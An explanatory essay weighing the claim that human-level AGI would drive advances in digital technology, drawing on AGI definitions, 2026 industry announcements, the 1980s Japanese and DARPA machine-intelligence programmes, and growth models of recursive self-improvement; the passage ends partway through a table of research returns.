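# Human-level artificial general intelligence as the driver of digital technology: the arguments for and against

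## What does the claim say?

Artificial general intelligence (AGI), or human-level AI, is artificial intelligence that matches people across nearly all cognitive tasks. Demis Hassabis, who co-founded the AI company DeepMind in 2010 and now runs it as Google DeepMind, built a business plan on the idea that AGI would produce most other advances. In a conversation at Stanford University, he recalled his pitch to investors: "Step one: Solve intelligence. Step two: Use it to solve everything else" (McDowell, 2026). By solving intelligence he meant building AGI. The mathematician I. J. Good had published a version of the idea in 1965.

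Hassabis first had science and medicine in mind for step two. DeepMind's AlphaFold, which predicts the three-dimensional shapes of proteins, came out of that ambition. Structural biologists had worked out about 150,000 protein structures over several decades, and AlphaFold predicted about 200 million. However, AlphaFold is narrow AI, trained for one kind of task. The best-known product of step two therefore appeared before anyone had completed step one. This is one reason some sceptics think narrower systems could do the work that promoters expect of AGI.

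Digital technology is only part of "everything else". It consists of software, the algorithms (step-by-step methods) that software carries out, the chips that run it, the networks that connect computers, and the security that keeps intruders out. These fields advance in different ways. A programmer can write and test a better sorting algorithm in an afternoon on one computer, whereas a better chip has to be made in a factory that costs billions of dollars and takes years to build.

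Hassabis also described AI as "a general purpose technology, maybe the general purpose technology". Economists use the term for a technology, such as electricity, that spreads widely, keeps improving and prompts inventions in the fields that use it. Electricity made the telephone and the radio possible, but people still had to invent them. Promoters of AGI expect more from it because it could do some of the inventing itself.

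### Three separate claims

The claim is that AGI would speed up or produce advances in all other digital technologies. Promoters usually add that AGI is within reach, and that companies and governments should therefore prioritize it over other technical projects. Each of these three claims needs its own evidence.

The driver claim is that if someone builds AGI, other technologies will advance faster. This could be true even if nobody ever builds it, just as it is true that a cure for ageing would upset pension systems, whether or not anyone finds one. Many sceptics don't address the driver claim and instead argue for the difficulty claim, that AGI is much harder to build than its promoters believe.

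Eric Schmidt, the former chief executive of Google, accepted one of the three claims, that AGI is near, and rejected another, that the industry should organise itself around pursuing it. Fortune (2025) reported that in April 2025 he expected AGI "within three to five years". A few months later, in the *New York Times*, he urged Silicon Valley to stop fixating on superhuman AI, arguing that the obsession distracted from building useful technology. A chip designer might instead agree that AGI would design better chips than her team does, but believe that it is fifty years away and spend her budget on ordinary design software.

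Even if AGI is the driver of digital technology and is near, it should be a priority only if two further premises hold. AGI must be worth its costs and dangers, and narrower systems must be unable to deliver the same advances sooner.

The driver claim also varies in strength. An AGI that made chip designers 10% faster would speed up chip design, but it would hardly justify the phrase "solve everything else". Promoters generally mean a much larger effect. Hassabis told his Stanford audience that AGI could have ten times the impact of the Industrial Revolution, ten times faster.

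### Basic concepts

Most companies trying to build AGI start from a large language model (LLM). An LLM is a neural network, a program whose behaviour depends on billions of adjustable numbers. Engineers train it to predict text, then train it further to follow instructions and solve problems. Training an LLM, running it and testing ideas about it all take processing power, called compute. An LLM becomes an agent when engineers connect it to tools such as a code editor or a browser and let it carry out a task over many steps.

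Researchers often describe how capable an agent is by its time horizon, the length of task it can complete at a stated success rate. Length is measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. An agent with a time horizon of two hours at a 50% success rate would complete about half of the programming jobs that take a skilled programmer about two hours, such as finding and fixing a fault in an unfamiliar program. The agent itself may need only ten minutes for each job. At an 80% success rate, the same agent's horizon would be shorter, because it succeeds that often only on easier jobs. A time horizon also applies only to the kind of task the researchers tested, so an agent with a long horizon in programming may have a short one in planning a building site.

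Long horizons in programming matter because much of AI research and development (AI R&D) consists of programming and running experiments on computers. If AI can do a large share of that work, a loop called recursive self-improvement may begin, in which AI helps to build better AI, which then helps more. This loop could run into a bottleneck, which is an input that limits overall progress because more of the other inputs cannot replace it. For example, a laboratory with enough compute for only ten experiments a day cannot run more, even if it has ten thousand AI researchers.

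### Definitions of AGI

OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT, defines AGI in its charter as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work", as quoted in Fox Business' *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang declares 'AGI has arrived'*. This definition concerns economic results and ignores how a system thinks. Rebecca Johnson, who studies AI evaluation at the University of Sydney, told Information Age, an Australian technology magazine, that it includes "a value judgement" about which work is economically valuable. It is also unclear whether the work includes manual jobs. If plumbing and nursing count, a system could outperform people at most office work and still not meet the definition.

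In *Levels of AGI* (2023), Meredith Ringel Morris and colleagues at Google DeepMind rated AI systems separately on generality and performance instead of setting a single threshold for AGI. An "emerging" system equals or slightly beats an unskilled person, a "competent" one does at least as well as the median skilled adult, an "expert" one reaches the 90th percentile, a "virtuoso" one reaches the 99th, and a "superhuman" one outperforms everybody. They classed AlphaFold as a superhuman narrow system and the ChatGPT of 2023 as an emerging general one.

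Much of the disagreement over AGI comes from confusing these two dimensions. In *AI labs are claiming "AGI" is imminent*, Musser gives the pocket calculator as an example of a superhuman but narrow machine, and the first LLMs as examples of general but barely articulate ones. Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a vice president at Google, and the computer scientist Peter Norvig argued in 2023 that AGI already existed, since LLMs could do things nobody had directly trained them to do. For them, generality was enough. Joscha Bach, who worked on AGI before the large companies took up the term, also demands efficiency. He told Musser that a truly intelligent system should not need the entire internet to learn.

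*A Definition of AGI* (October 2025), by Dan Hendrycks and colleagues, defines AGI as AI that can match or exceed the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. It scores AI systems on ten broad abilities, including mathematics, reasoning about new problems, visual processing and the storage of long-term memories. The abilities come from a theory that psychologists developed through decades of human intelligence testing, and each counts for 10% of the total. OpenAI's GPT-4, from 2023, scored 27%, and its GPT-5, from August 2025, scored 57%. GPT-5 did very well in mathematics but scored zero for storing long-term memories. The equal weights are a weakness, because a system could score 90% with no lasting memory and so start each day of a year-long chip project without remembering the previous days' work.

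Hassabis sets a higher bar than Hendrycks and colleagues, comparing a machine with everything that human brains have achieved instead of with one educated adult. *AI as the Ultimate Tool for Science* (Hassabis and Manyika, 2026) discusses his definition: "a system that exhibits all the cognitive capabilities the human mind has". He chose the human mind as the reference point because it is the only known proof that general intelligence is possible. He proposes a test that very few people could pass, which is to train a system on nothing later than 1910 and see whether it arrives at general relativity, as Einstein did in 1915. Early in 2026 he thought the answer was "clearly no". He said the models of the time could solve hard problems but could not pose a deep new question, and that they still made elementary mistakes in mathematics when someone reworded a question slightly.

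### The announcements of 2026

Several industry leaders said in 2026 that AGI had arrived or nearly arrived. Jensen Huang, the chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, said so in March on Lex Fridman's podcast, where he defined AGI as the ability to create a $1 billion company (Roytburg, 2026, *AGI is here, Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang has declared*). Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, told *Forbes* that "we basically have built AGI, or very close to it". He took it back a few days later, according to techyes' *Sam Altman kinda-sorta-almost declares AGI*, saying that he had meant the remark spiritually and that AGI still needed "a lot of medium-sized breakthroughs". In July he went further on another podcast and said, "We're now, like, in the singularity". *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman claims AI singularity has arrived* (ABC News, 2026) explains the singularity as the point at which AI can improve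 itself. A system could in principle achieve this recursive self-improvement without matching people at everything else.

On 3 September OpenAI released its model GPT-6 Astra. Greg Brockman, the company's president, closed the press briefing with the words "Welcome to the AGI era". *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (Axios, 2026) reports that Brockman personally believed OpenAI had reached AGI but left users to decide whether Astra met the definition. He made no formal declaration. *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour* (Siegler, 2026) quotes an account of the briefing in which he called AGI a "gray, fuzzy thing" and a "mission concept or spiritual concept". An earlier agreement between OpenAI and Microsoft had made AGI a contractual trigger, but Brockman said that this no longer applied.

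Three days later, Huang posted "AGI has arrived" on X. He did not repeat his billion-dollar test or offer another. Forrester's *AGI Has Arrived, But It's Just Barely Competent* reports that Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and prominent critic of the AI industry, replied that Huang had given "no evidence and no definitions". Nvidia and OpenAI both had something to gain from the announcement. Nvidia made the chips on which OpenAI trained Astra, and OpenAI was preparing to sell shares to the public, with a reported target valuation above $1 trillion, according to Gizmodo's *OpenAI Claims We're in the 'AGI Era' With Release of GPT-6 Astra*. TechSpot reports that Huang himself had described the milestone as senseless on a recent earnings call.

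Self-interest does not make the announcements false. Astra can lay out a printed circuit board, build a three-dimensional scene in a game engine and draft a tax return, and it helped improve a mathematical result on gaps between prime numbers. Whether these abilities amount to AGI depends on the definition.

| Definition of AGI | Where AI stood |
|---|---|
| Top-tier scores on professional and standardised tests, which Fox Business gives as Huang and Nvidia's definition | Close by 2023, when OpenAI reported that GPT-4 scored around the top tenth on a simulated bar exam |
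| Creating a $1 billion company (Huang, March 2026) | "A hypothetical" in September 2026, in the words of the analyst Gil Luria, whom Roytburg interviewed |
| Outperforming people at most economically valuable work (OpenAI) | In dispute: Brockman thinks OpenAI has got there, and Johnson sees serious flaws in the claims about Astra |
| Competent or better across a wide range of tasks (*Levels of AGI*) | One level below this in 2023 |
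| A score of 100% on ten abilities (Hendrycks and colleagues) | 57% for GPT-5 in 2025 |
| All the cognitive capabilities of the human mind (Hassabis) | Not met early in 2026, before Astra, as Hassabis and Manyika record |

Toby Walsh, the chief scientist of the AI institute at the University of New South Wales, was using something like Hassabis's definition when he told Information Age he was very confident that Astra would fail at trivial things an eight-year-old can do. He may well be right, and Brockman could agree with him, since a system can do most paid work and still fail at a child's puzzle. Critics can also set too high a standard. Marcus and Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI researcher, listed ten feats, including writing an Oscar-calibre screenplay. Hardly any well-educated adult can do that, and Forrester objects that several of the feats look more like superintelligence, meaning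 intelligence beyond the human level.

The choice of definition affects the driver claim too. If AGI means high marks in professional exams, it may well be here, but good exam results give little reason to expect that it will transform chip design. OpenAI's definition nearly guarantees the driver claim, because writing software and designing chips are economically valuable work, and a machine that outperforms people at most such work will probably outperform them at these. But it is much harder to show that AGI in this sense has arrived. An argument equivocates if it uses the exam definition to claim that AGI is here and OpenAI's definition to predict its benefits.

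### Two senses of "drive"

AI can drive another technology by supplying it with ideas and labour. Altman gave a small example from Astra's research into the supply chain for chips that OpenAI wants to produce. He said the model identified a part of the chain that he had not thought to ask about. An AI that designs a circuit, finds a faster algorithm or repairs a security hole also contributes directly to digital technology. This is what Hassabis meant by step two, and the claim that AGI drives digital technology depends on this sense of "drive".

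AI can also drive a technology by creating demand for it. OpenAI trained Astra on more than 100,000 of Nvidia's processors, and Huang wrote that 400,000 more were about to come online. Nvidia's quarterly revenue reached $96 billion in the summer of 2026, up 106% from a year earlier. That money pays for better chips and faster networks, whether or not AI helps to design them. Railways drove the steel industry in a similar way in the nineteenth century, by buying enormous quantities of steel without designing it.

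This kind of demand can exist without AGI. Investors only have to believe that AGI is coming, or that the AI already on sale will pay for the equipment. If they are wrong, the chips will still have improved. Nvidia's sales are therefore good evidence that AI drives chip development by creating demand, but almost no evidence that AGI would drive it by supplying ideas and labour.

Basil Halperin, an economist at the University of Virginia, has suggested looking for the larger effect in real interest rates (rates after inflation). If people expect AI to make the economy grow much faster, they expect to be richer later and have less reason to save now, so real rates should rise. His rule of thumb, as he explained it to Roytburg, is that real rates rise by about one percentage point for each extra point of growth. Real rates have climbed by three to four points since 2021, but Halperin attributes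 some of that to the large cloud companies' capital spending, now around 2% of US output a year, which fits the demand sense of the claim. The economists Isaiah Andrews and Maryam Farboodi found that long-term Treasury yields fell on average by more than a tenth of a point around major model releases. Halperin takes this as a sign that investors were disappointed. Yields move for many reasons and investors can be wrong, so the finding is weak evidence about what AI will do, but it does suggest that the bond market had not priced in an AGI that transforms everything else.

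## Where did the idea come from, and what happened when governments acted on it?

The argument that intelligent machines would produce other advances is about sixty years old. Good (1965), in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". Good had worked on Alan Turing's code-breaking team during the Second World War. His argument has four steps:

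1. Designing machines is an intellectual activity.
2. An ultraintelligent machine could therefore design better machines than people can.
3. These would include more intelligent successors, which would be better designers still. Good called the result an "intelligence explosion".
4. People would then have no need to invent anything else.

Irving John Good concluded that the first ultraintelligent machine would be "the last invention that man need ever make", provided it was docile enough to tell people how to keep it under control. The passage appears in organism.earth's *All quotes from Irving John Good's*.

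The first two steps are hard to dispute because the definition covers every intellectual activity. The claim that artificial general intelligence would drive digital technology depends on little else. Writing software, devising algorithms and laying out chips are intellectual activities, so a machine that far surpassed people at all of them would improve digital technology even if it never designed a successor.

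The third step is less certain. People would have designed the first ultraintelligent machine, so a better designer ought to be able to improve on it. But each improvement may be harder to find than the last, a possibility economists have since modeled mathematically. Good also compared his machine with a single person, whereas modern chips come from thousands of people working together. A machine cleverer than any one engineer at a chip company might not outdo the whole company unless many copies of it were running.

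Good's machine is also far more capable than AGI. A machine that only matched people at design would have to help by working faster, more cheaply or in greater numbers.

Good believed that designers would first need to understand more about the human brain, human thought or both, and he proposed a theory of how groups of brain cells store memories and meanings. In the same decade, Herbert Simon and Marvin Minsky, two founders of AI research, predicted when human-level machines would arrive. In the early 1980s two governments organised large computing programmes around machine intelligence. Both expected this work to advance other parts of computing, though neither set out to build anything as capable as Good's machine.

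### Japan's Fifth Generation project

Engineers had numbered the earlier generations of computers by their components, from vacuum tubes to chips holding very large numbers of transistors. Planners at Japan's Ministry of International Trade and Industry (MITI) defined the fifth generation by its purpose, which was to reason with stored knowledge. They took three years and more than a hundred meetings to settle on this goal, according to an account by Koichi Furukawa, one of the project's researchers, reproduced in *Fifth Generation Computer System (FGCS) summary* (Kahaner, 1993).

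National pride mattered too. When the project began, the computer scientist Ehud Shapiro wrote that it would refute accusations that Japan only exploited knowledge from abroad. He quoted that passage in his later evaluation of the results (Shapiro, 1992).

In 1982 MITI and private companies set up the Institute for New Generation Computer Technology (ICOT) to run the project. ICOT's *Overview of The Fifth Generation Computer Systems Project* gives the founding idea as "logical inference using knowledge bases". Such a program consists of facts and rules, and the computer works out what follows from them. For example, it can deduce that Ken is Aiko's grandfather from a rule about grandfathers and the facts that Ken is Yumi's father and Yumi is Aiko's mother.

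The rest of the plan followed from this choice. ICOT would need processors built for deduction, many of them working in parallel, databases of knowledge, a new operating system and a programming language based on logic. *Fifth Generation Computer Systems*, Moto-oka's collection of papers from an October 1981 conference in Tokyo, includes separate research plans for chips, inference hardware and an "intelligent man-machine interface". In *The FGCS Project and Machine Translation Systems* (1987), Kazuhiro Fuchi of ICOT added translation between languages as a typical use.

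MITI planned a ten-year project and later added an eleventh year. It spent about 8 billion yen on the first stage, 22 billion on the second and 25 billion on the third. Ishikawa (1993), in *A Retrospective and Prospects of the Fifth Generation Computer Project*, puts the total at 54.15 billion yen, or $417 million, and the staff at around 100 young engineers. The project aimed to build a thousand-processor prototype that could make 100 million to 1 billion logical inferences per second.

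The IPSJ Computer Museum's *Start of the 5th Generation Computer Project for Knowledge-Based Information Processing* records five models that ICOT built, including one with 512 processors and one with 256. ICOT's figure of about 1,000 processors counts them "in total" across its machines. Furukawa's performance figures imply about 200,000 inferences per second for each processor, so 512 processors running at full efficiency would have reached roughly the bottom of the target range.

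The software was a more original achievement. The project began with Prolog, an existing logic language, but its researchers found that Prolog had no built-in way to run many operations at once. One of them, Kazunori Ueda, designed a replacement, which became the basis of the project's own language, KL1. ICOT used KL1 to write an operating system, a theorem prover and a legal reasoning system, and reported that parallel programs ran dozens to hundreds of times faster on many processors than on one.

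In *Evaluation Report on the FGCS Project* (1992), Wolfgang Bibel also praised the "enormous gains" from parallelism and the use of logic as a single framework for hardware and software. He knew the subject well but was hardly neutral, since he worked on logic programs himself and had lectured at the 1981 conference.

The large KL1 programs ran properly only on ICOT's special machines, so as the main project ended, MITI funded two more years of work to move the software to ordinary computers running Unix. The inference machines had benefited from general progress in chips. Kahaner records that ICOT's first model needed more than ten circuit boards for its central processor, the second needed three and the last needed one, while chip capacity roughly quadrupled every three years "in accordance with past trends". There is little sign that the AI machines improved chips in return.

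### DARPA's Strategic Computing Initiative

Japan's announcement alarmed the US Congress and helped DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, win money for its own programme. DARPA wanted computers that could adapt to surprises in the field. The programme's founding plan, *Strategic Computing* (1983), illustrates the need with a radar designed to track aircraft automatically. The enemy owned the same radar and worked out how to defeat it. Its aircraft approached in groups of four and split up in four directions as they came over the horizon, and the radar jittered around the middle of the group until it lost them all. The solution was simple, but programmers had to write it at home and fly it out to the radar sites, which took several days.

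DARPA chose three military applications to "pull" the rest of the technology: a vehicle that could drive itself, an electronic assistant for pilots, and a system to help run a naval battle group. The vehicle would need machine vision, vision would need faster computers, and faster computers would need better chips. This is the demand sense of the driver claim, in which AI drives other technology by requiring it to improve. DARPA also expected AI to supply ideas, and predicted that carmakers and aerospace companies would use intelligent design software.

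DARPA estimated that the first five years would cost about $600 million. Of the $295 million it budgeted for the first three years, $159 million was for the underlying technologies and only $48 million was for the military applications. Most of the rest was for shared facilities such as networks and chip-making services.

The idea of pull was partly a sales pitch. Robert Kahn, who ran DARPA's computing office and conceived the programme, wanted to develop the technologies first and then see what uses they made possible. The Good Science Project recounts that nobody thought this version would win support in Washington, so Robert Cooper, the agency's director, built the pitch around the three military systems. The 1983 plan combined both approaches without reconciling them.

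Roland and Shiman (2002), in *Strategic Computing*, put the final bill at just over $1 billion for 1983 to 1993. DARPA commissioned their history and later withdrew its funding, and the two historians never had full access to the agency's files. Their account of the results is mixed:

| Part of the programme | Result |
|---|---|
| Self-driving land vehicle | Cancelled, although Carnegie Mellon University continued with its own research vehicles |
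| Pilot's assistant | Cancelled after producing some useful components |
| Naval battle management | Two working planning and analysis systems for the navy |
| Expert systems (programs that apply rules gathered from human experts) | Useful for particular planning tasks, but researchers could not combine the parts into one general system |
| Machine vision | No method that could reliably turn image data into a coherent picture |
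| Speech and language | Met or exceeded the goals of 1983 |
| Parallel computers | Working machines that were very hard to program and suited only some problems |
| Chip-making service for researchers (MOSIS, which predated the programme) | Kept up with the state of the art and let universities test their own designs |

The 1983 plan singled out expert systems for "perhaps the most stunning advances" in the field. Roland and Shiman count them, along with computer vision, among the greatest disappointments. Yet DART, a narrow planning program that helped to organise military transport, reportedly contributed enough to the Gulf War of 1991 to justify everything the programme had spent on AI. This claim is second-hand, and it is hard to put a monetary value on a military success.

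By the late 1980s it was clear that the programme would not achieve machine intelligence. DARPA moved its effort to high-performance computing, meaning fast numerical calculation for scientific and engineering problems. *Computer technology*, a review of the history published in Issues in Science and Technology, argues that calling the programme a failure would be misleading, because its aims were varied and had to change as researchers learned more. That judgement is fair for the speech systems and the parallel computers. But Congress had paid for intelligent machines, and as Roland and Shiman conclude, the programme produced components without ever connecting them into the promised system.

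### What moved computing instead

Most of the huge changes in computing between 1983 and 1993 had little to do with either programme. Cheap microprocessors put computers on office desks and in homes. Networks connected them, and in 1991 Tim Berners-Lee, a programmer at the physics laboratory CERN, released the web as a way of sharing documents.

General-purpose computers also overtook machines built specially for AI. DARPA bought its researchers computers designed to run Lisp, the language AI researchers then favoured, just as they were switching to ordinary workstations. Carnegie Mellon's third self-driving research vehicle used a laptop that had not come from the programme. ICOT's move to Unix was part of the same trend.

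Networking is a more striking case, because DARPA had already built the ARPANET, a forerunner of the internet. The 1983 plan included networks, mainly so that researchers in different places could work together, but Roland and Shiman describe how Barry Leiner, a DARPA manager, kept networking research out of the programme. By the time the programme took up networking in the late 1980s, the National Science Foundation had taken over as the technology's leading government supporter. Roland and Shiman call this omission "the great lacuna", since the programme was meant to connect technologies and had left out networking.

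Neither programme built AGI, so their results don't refute the claim that AGI is the driver of digital technology. They did test whether making machine intelligence the goal is a good way to advance the rest of computing, and the results give that idea only modest support. Parallel computing gained from both programmes, but chips, personal computers and networks advanced quickly without being organised around AI. Roland and Shiman judge that Kahn's approach looks more realistic in retrospect than Cooper's. Expert systems were good at planning, so planning applications followed, but machine vision did not work on schedule even though the self-driving vehicle needed it.

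The programmes' size probably mattered as well. Together they cost about $1.4 billion over a decade, without adjusting for inflation. Nvidia took in that much in about a day and a half in the summer of 2026. On those budgets, MITI and DARPA could pay for prototypes but could hardly redirect the world's chip industry as AI companies can today.

The record gives more support to the difficulty claim, because well-informed planners badly misjudged which parts of intelligence were achievable. It also shows the risk of ruling out an approach too early. Roland and Shiman mention "the new connectionism", research modelled on the connections between brain cells, and note that it had faded from prominence before the programme ended. LLMs descend from that research, and engineers train them on thousands of parallel processors. The planners of the 1980s were right about parallel computing, but they expected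 it to run systems of logical rules.

### Kurzweil, McDermott and Goertzel

Machine intelligence fell out of favour with funders, and in the 2000s most AI researchers worked on narrow problems. The inventor Ray Kurzweil revived the larger ambition in his book *The Singularity Is Near* (2005). According to Fourmilab's summary, he argued that if the price of computing power kept falling, by around 2020 about $1,000 would buy as much of it as a human brain has. Scientists would then work out the brain's structure and emulate it in software. By around 2030 this would give them a machine that could pass the Turing test, in which a judge holding a typed conversation tries to tell a machine from a person. Runaway growth in machine intelligence would follow, much as in Good's third step.

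Kurzweil defended the forecast to AI researchers in July 2006. In the title of his talk, he expressed confidence that a machine could pass the test within a quarter of a century. Chao and Aggarwal (2006), who recorded the title in *AAAI Fellows' Symposium*, also noted Minsky's remark that nobody could yet tell a machine to tie shoelaces.

Drew McDermott, a computer scientist at Yale University, replied to the book in a journal article, *Kurzweil's argument for the success of AI* (McDermott, 2006). Proulx (2007) lists three objections he made: Kurzweil had not proved that a singularity was coming, scanning a brain into a computer would not explain how human intelligence works, and it was unrealistic to suppose that machines could keep increasing their abilities without limit.

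The second objection rests on a real gap in Kurzweil's argument. If engineers copied a brain perfectly and the copy could think, they would have a human-level machine, but they might not know how to improve it, just as a surgeon doesn't know how to make a patient cleverer. The objection therefore weakens the prediction of runaway growth more than the prediction of human-level AI, although engineers could still run the copy faster or make more copies.

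Ben Goertzel, an AI researcher who wanted to build general systems, joined the exchange a year later. In *Human-level artificial general intelligence and the possibility of a technological singularity*, Goertzel (2007) distinguished narrow AI from artificial general intelligence. He preferred the latter term to Kurzweil's "strong AI", which the philosopher John Searle had already used in another sense. He also preferred it to "human-level AI", because people may not have the best possible minds and the human level is hard to define. He granted that most AI research of the time was narrow, but argued that general intelligence deserved serious work of its own.

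Goertzel agreed that Kurzweil was too confident. He wanted forecasts to include ranges of uncertainty and proposed that experts compare several possible futures, including steady progress, a dead end and a singularity. He also offered a route to AGI that did not depend on scanning brains. Programmers could put talking parrots into Second Life, an online virtual world, and give them software for learning language. Thousands of human players would teach them through conversation. Proulx reports that Goertzel thought such systems might arrive before a full emulation of the human brain.

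Events have since tested parts of all three positions. Computing power did become much cheaper, as Kurzweil expected. It is unclear whether $1,000 bought the equivalent of a brain by 2020, because estimates of the brain's computing power differ by factors of thousands. His next step was brain emulation, but the LLMs that now prompt talk of AGI didn't need it. They learned to converse fluently by training on text, years before his date for the Turing test. This also weakens Good's view that designers would need a better understanding of the brain, although nobody has yet built the ultraintelligent machine he had in mind.

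McDermott may still be right that a scan would not explain intelligence. That objection is now less of an obstacle to AGI because engineers have built LLMs without fully understanding how they work. His doubt about unlimited growth remains untested. Any physical machine must have limits, so the driver claim depends on how far AI can improve before it reaches them.

Goertzel was right that a system could learn language from large numbers of people without anyone copying a brain, although his parrots did not lead to today's AI. LLMs learned from text written by millions of people, much of it on the web, a technology that neither government programme had planned.

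## How would general intelligence speed up other technologies?

Good argued that a machine able to design machines would improve every other technology, but he did not work out how fast. Economists have since written equations for the speed, which depends on two opposing effects. Better AI adds to the labour available for research, but each new improvement tends to be harder to find than the last.

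### Copying skilled labour

Digital technologies improve largely through skilled mental work, which an AGI could do. Each human chip designer needs years of university and practice. Training an AI is also slow and expensive, but a company could then copy it, paying only for the compute to run each extra copy. With enough compute, an AGI could also think faster than a person. It could already be skilled in both cryptography and chip design, so it wouldn't have to retrain to move between them as a human cryptographer would.

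Davidson and Houlden (2025) illustrate the possible scale in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, a paper from Forethought, a research organisation that studies the effects of advanced AI. They imagine an AI company with 1,000 researchers and enough compute to run the equivalent of a million human brains. The company could replace each researcher with 30 AI systems that think 30 times as fast, which would give it about 900 times as much research labour. This estimate assumes that a brain performs about 10^15 operations a second, a figure that could be badly wrong.

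AI systems that do research might also work together more easily than people do. Eth and Davidson (2025), in *Will AI R&D Automation cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, point out that a system could develop a research plan and then copy itself, so every member of the new team would already know the plan.

### AI as a method of invention

Some inventions improve the process of inventing itself, whereas electricity and other earlier general-purpose technologies left the inventing to people. In 1957 the economist Zvi Griliches gave the example of hybrid corn, a method of breeding that seed companies used to develop varieties for different regions. Iain Cockburn, Rebecca Henderson and Scott Stern applied his idea to AI in *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on Innovation* (2018), arguing that deep learning, which trains neural networks with many layers, could be both a general-purpose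 technology and a method of invention. Because deep learning finds patterns in data, it might help any field that has enough data, not just a single field such as plant breeding.

In Agrawal, McHale and Oettl's view, researchers create new knowledge by combining what they already know. The number of possible combinations quickly exceeds what a laboratory could test. A thousand known materials make about 500,000 pairs and 166 million groups of three. In *AI, Innovation, and Economic Growth*, Oettl (2026) argues that AI changes research by helping people search these possibilities. He traces much of the disagreement among economists to whether AI helps produce knowledge at all. An AI that only answers customers' calls makes a company cheaper to run, but one that finds new ideas could make technology improve faster.

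A person using a search tool still has to choose the question and judge the answer. An AGI would do those jobs too, so it would be a replacement for the inventor as well as a tool. Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones modelled this change in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth* (2017) by treating the production of ideas as a set of tasks that machines progressively take over. Under some conditions growth speeds up without limit, but the tasks that only people can do may hold growth back. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, credit this work as one of the two foundations of their subject.

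### The idea-production equation

Eth and Davidson illustrate the two opposing effects with an example. One AI researcher writes one paper a month, and two papers contain enough new ideas to double the efficiency of AI software. After two months, the same computers can therefore run two AI researchers. If the next doubling takes three papers, the pair will finish them in a month and a half, and progress will speed up. If it takes six papers, they will need three months, and progress will slow down. If it takes four, twice as many as the first doubling, they will again need two months, and the pace will stay the same.

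Economists use a more general version, which goes back to a model that Charles Jones published in 1995:

growth rate of A = δ × L^λ × A^(−β)

- **A** is the level of the technology, such as the efficiency of an algorithm or the density of transistors on a chip. Its growth rate is its proportional increase per year.
- **L** is the amount of research labour.
- **λ** (lambda) measures the returns to more researchers. If λ is 1, twice as many researchers produce twice the growth. If λ is 0.6, they produce only about 1.5 times the growth, because some of them duplicate each other's work or wait for each other's results.
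- **β** (beta) measures how fast ideas get harder to find. If β is 0.5, each doubling of A cuts the growth rate by about 29% for the same number of researchers.
- **δ** (delta) is a constant that sets the starting speed.

The number of human researchers does not rise automatically when a technology improves. If L stays the same and β is above zero, growth slows. Industries have avoided this by hiring more and more researchers.

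AI could change this because doubling the efficiency of AI software lets the same computers run twice as many AI researchers. L then grows in proportion to A. Putting A in place of L in the equation makes the growth rate proportional to A^λ × A^(−β), which is A^(λ−β). Growth therefore accelerates only if λ is greater than β. Each doubling takes 2^(β−λ) times as long as the one before.

Suppose that λ is 0.6 and the first doubling takes 12 months. The results for three values of β are:

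| | β = 0.5 | β = 0.6 | β = 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length of each doubling compared with the last | 0.93 times | The same | 1.11 times |
| Length of the eleventh doubling | 6 months | 12 months | 34 months |
| Time for ten doublings, roughly a thousandfold improvement | 7.5 years | 10 years | 17 years |
| Time for endless doublings | About 15 years | No limit | No limit |

With β at 0.5, the first doubling takes 12 months, the second 11.2 and the third 10.4. Each takes about 0.933 times as long as the one before, so infinitely many doublings would take only 12 ÷ (1 − 0.933), or about 179 months, which is just under 15 years. No real technology can improve infinitely, so the equation must stop applying before then.

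With β at 0.75, progress slows, but a thousandfold improvement still takes only 17 years, which is slightly faster than doubling every two years. The claim that AGI would drive digital technology therefore does not require an intelligence explosion.

The acceleration depends on better technology producing more research labour. Davidson and Houlden note that Aghion, Jones and Jones give a different condition for infinite progress in finite time, that β is below zero. This would mean ideas get easier to find as technology advances. Davidson and Houlden don't need this condition because better software adds to L in their model.

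Dividing λ by β gives the return to research, r. Growth accelerates when r is above 1, and in the table above r is 1.2, 1 and 0.8. r is easier to measure than λ or β alone because, when a technology grows steadily, r is its growth rate divided by the growth rate of research effort. This is the number of times the technology doubles each time research effort doubles.

### Are ideas getting harder to find?

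Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2017), in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, compared the growth of several technologies with the research effort behind them. They divided research spending by the earnings of highly educated workers to estimate how many researchers it could pay for. They then divided each technology's growth rate by this number to get its research productivity.

Their best-known case is Moore's Law, the doubling of transistor density on chips about every two years. Keeping up that pace took more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s, so research productivity fell by about 6.8% a year. It fell by about 5% a year for crop seeds, and it also fell at more than 85% of the firms in their sample. Across the whole US economy, research effort had risen 23-fold since the 1930s while research productivity had fallen 41-fold. β was above zero in almost every case they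 studied.

Equitable Growth's *Must-Read* questions how much this proves, objecting to exponential growth as the natural yardstick. It argues that chips had become about 32 million times as dense since 1970, so the next doubling was a far larger step than the first and unsurprisingly took more people. This is a fair complaint about the paper's title, but it does not affect the equation, which measures progress in doublings.

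*Second-wave endogenous growth models and automation* makes a more serious objection. When a product becomes too hard to improve, companies may replace it with a new one that has more room for improvement. Extra researchers would then spread across more products, while the returns on each product stayed steady. If this is how technology develops, Bloom and colleagues have exaggerated the problem of diminishing returns. But many more AI researchers might then produce more kinds of software and chips instead of improving each kind faster.

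Falling research productivity does not by itself rule out acceleration. Transistor density grew by about 35% a year while research effort grew by about 7%, so r, the ratio of the two growth rates, was about 5. In the whole economy, effort grew by 4.3% a year and productivity by only one or two per cent, so r was below 0.5. The evidence from Bloom and colleagues is therefore quite encouraging about acceleration in chips but discouraging about the economy as a whole.

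Software lies between the two. Eth and Davidson report estimates by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI. For computer vision, Epoch compared training efficiency with the number of people who had published on the subject. The table combines Epoch's results with the other estimates.

| Technology | Return to research (r) |
|---|---|
| US economy since the 1930s, calculated from Bloom and colleagues | Below 0.5 |
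| Computer chess | 0.8 |
| Linear programming (finding the best plan under fixed constraints) | 1.1 |
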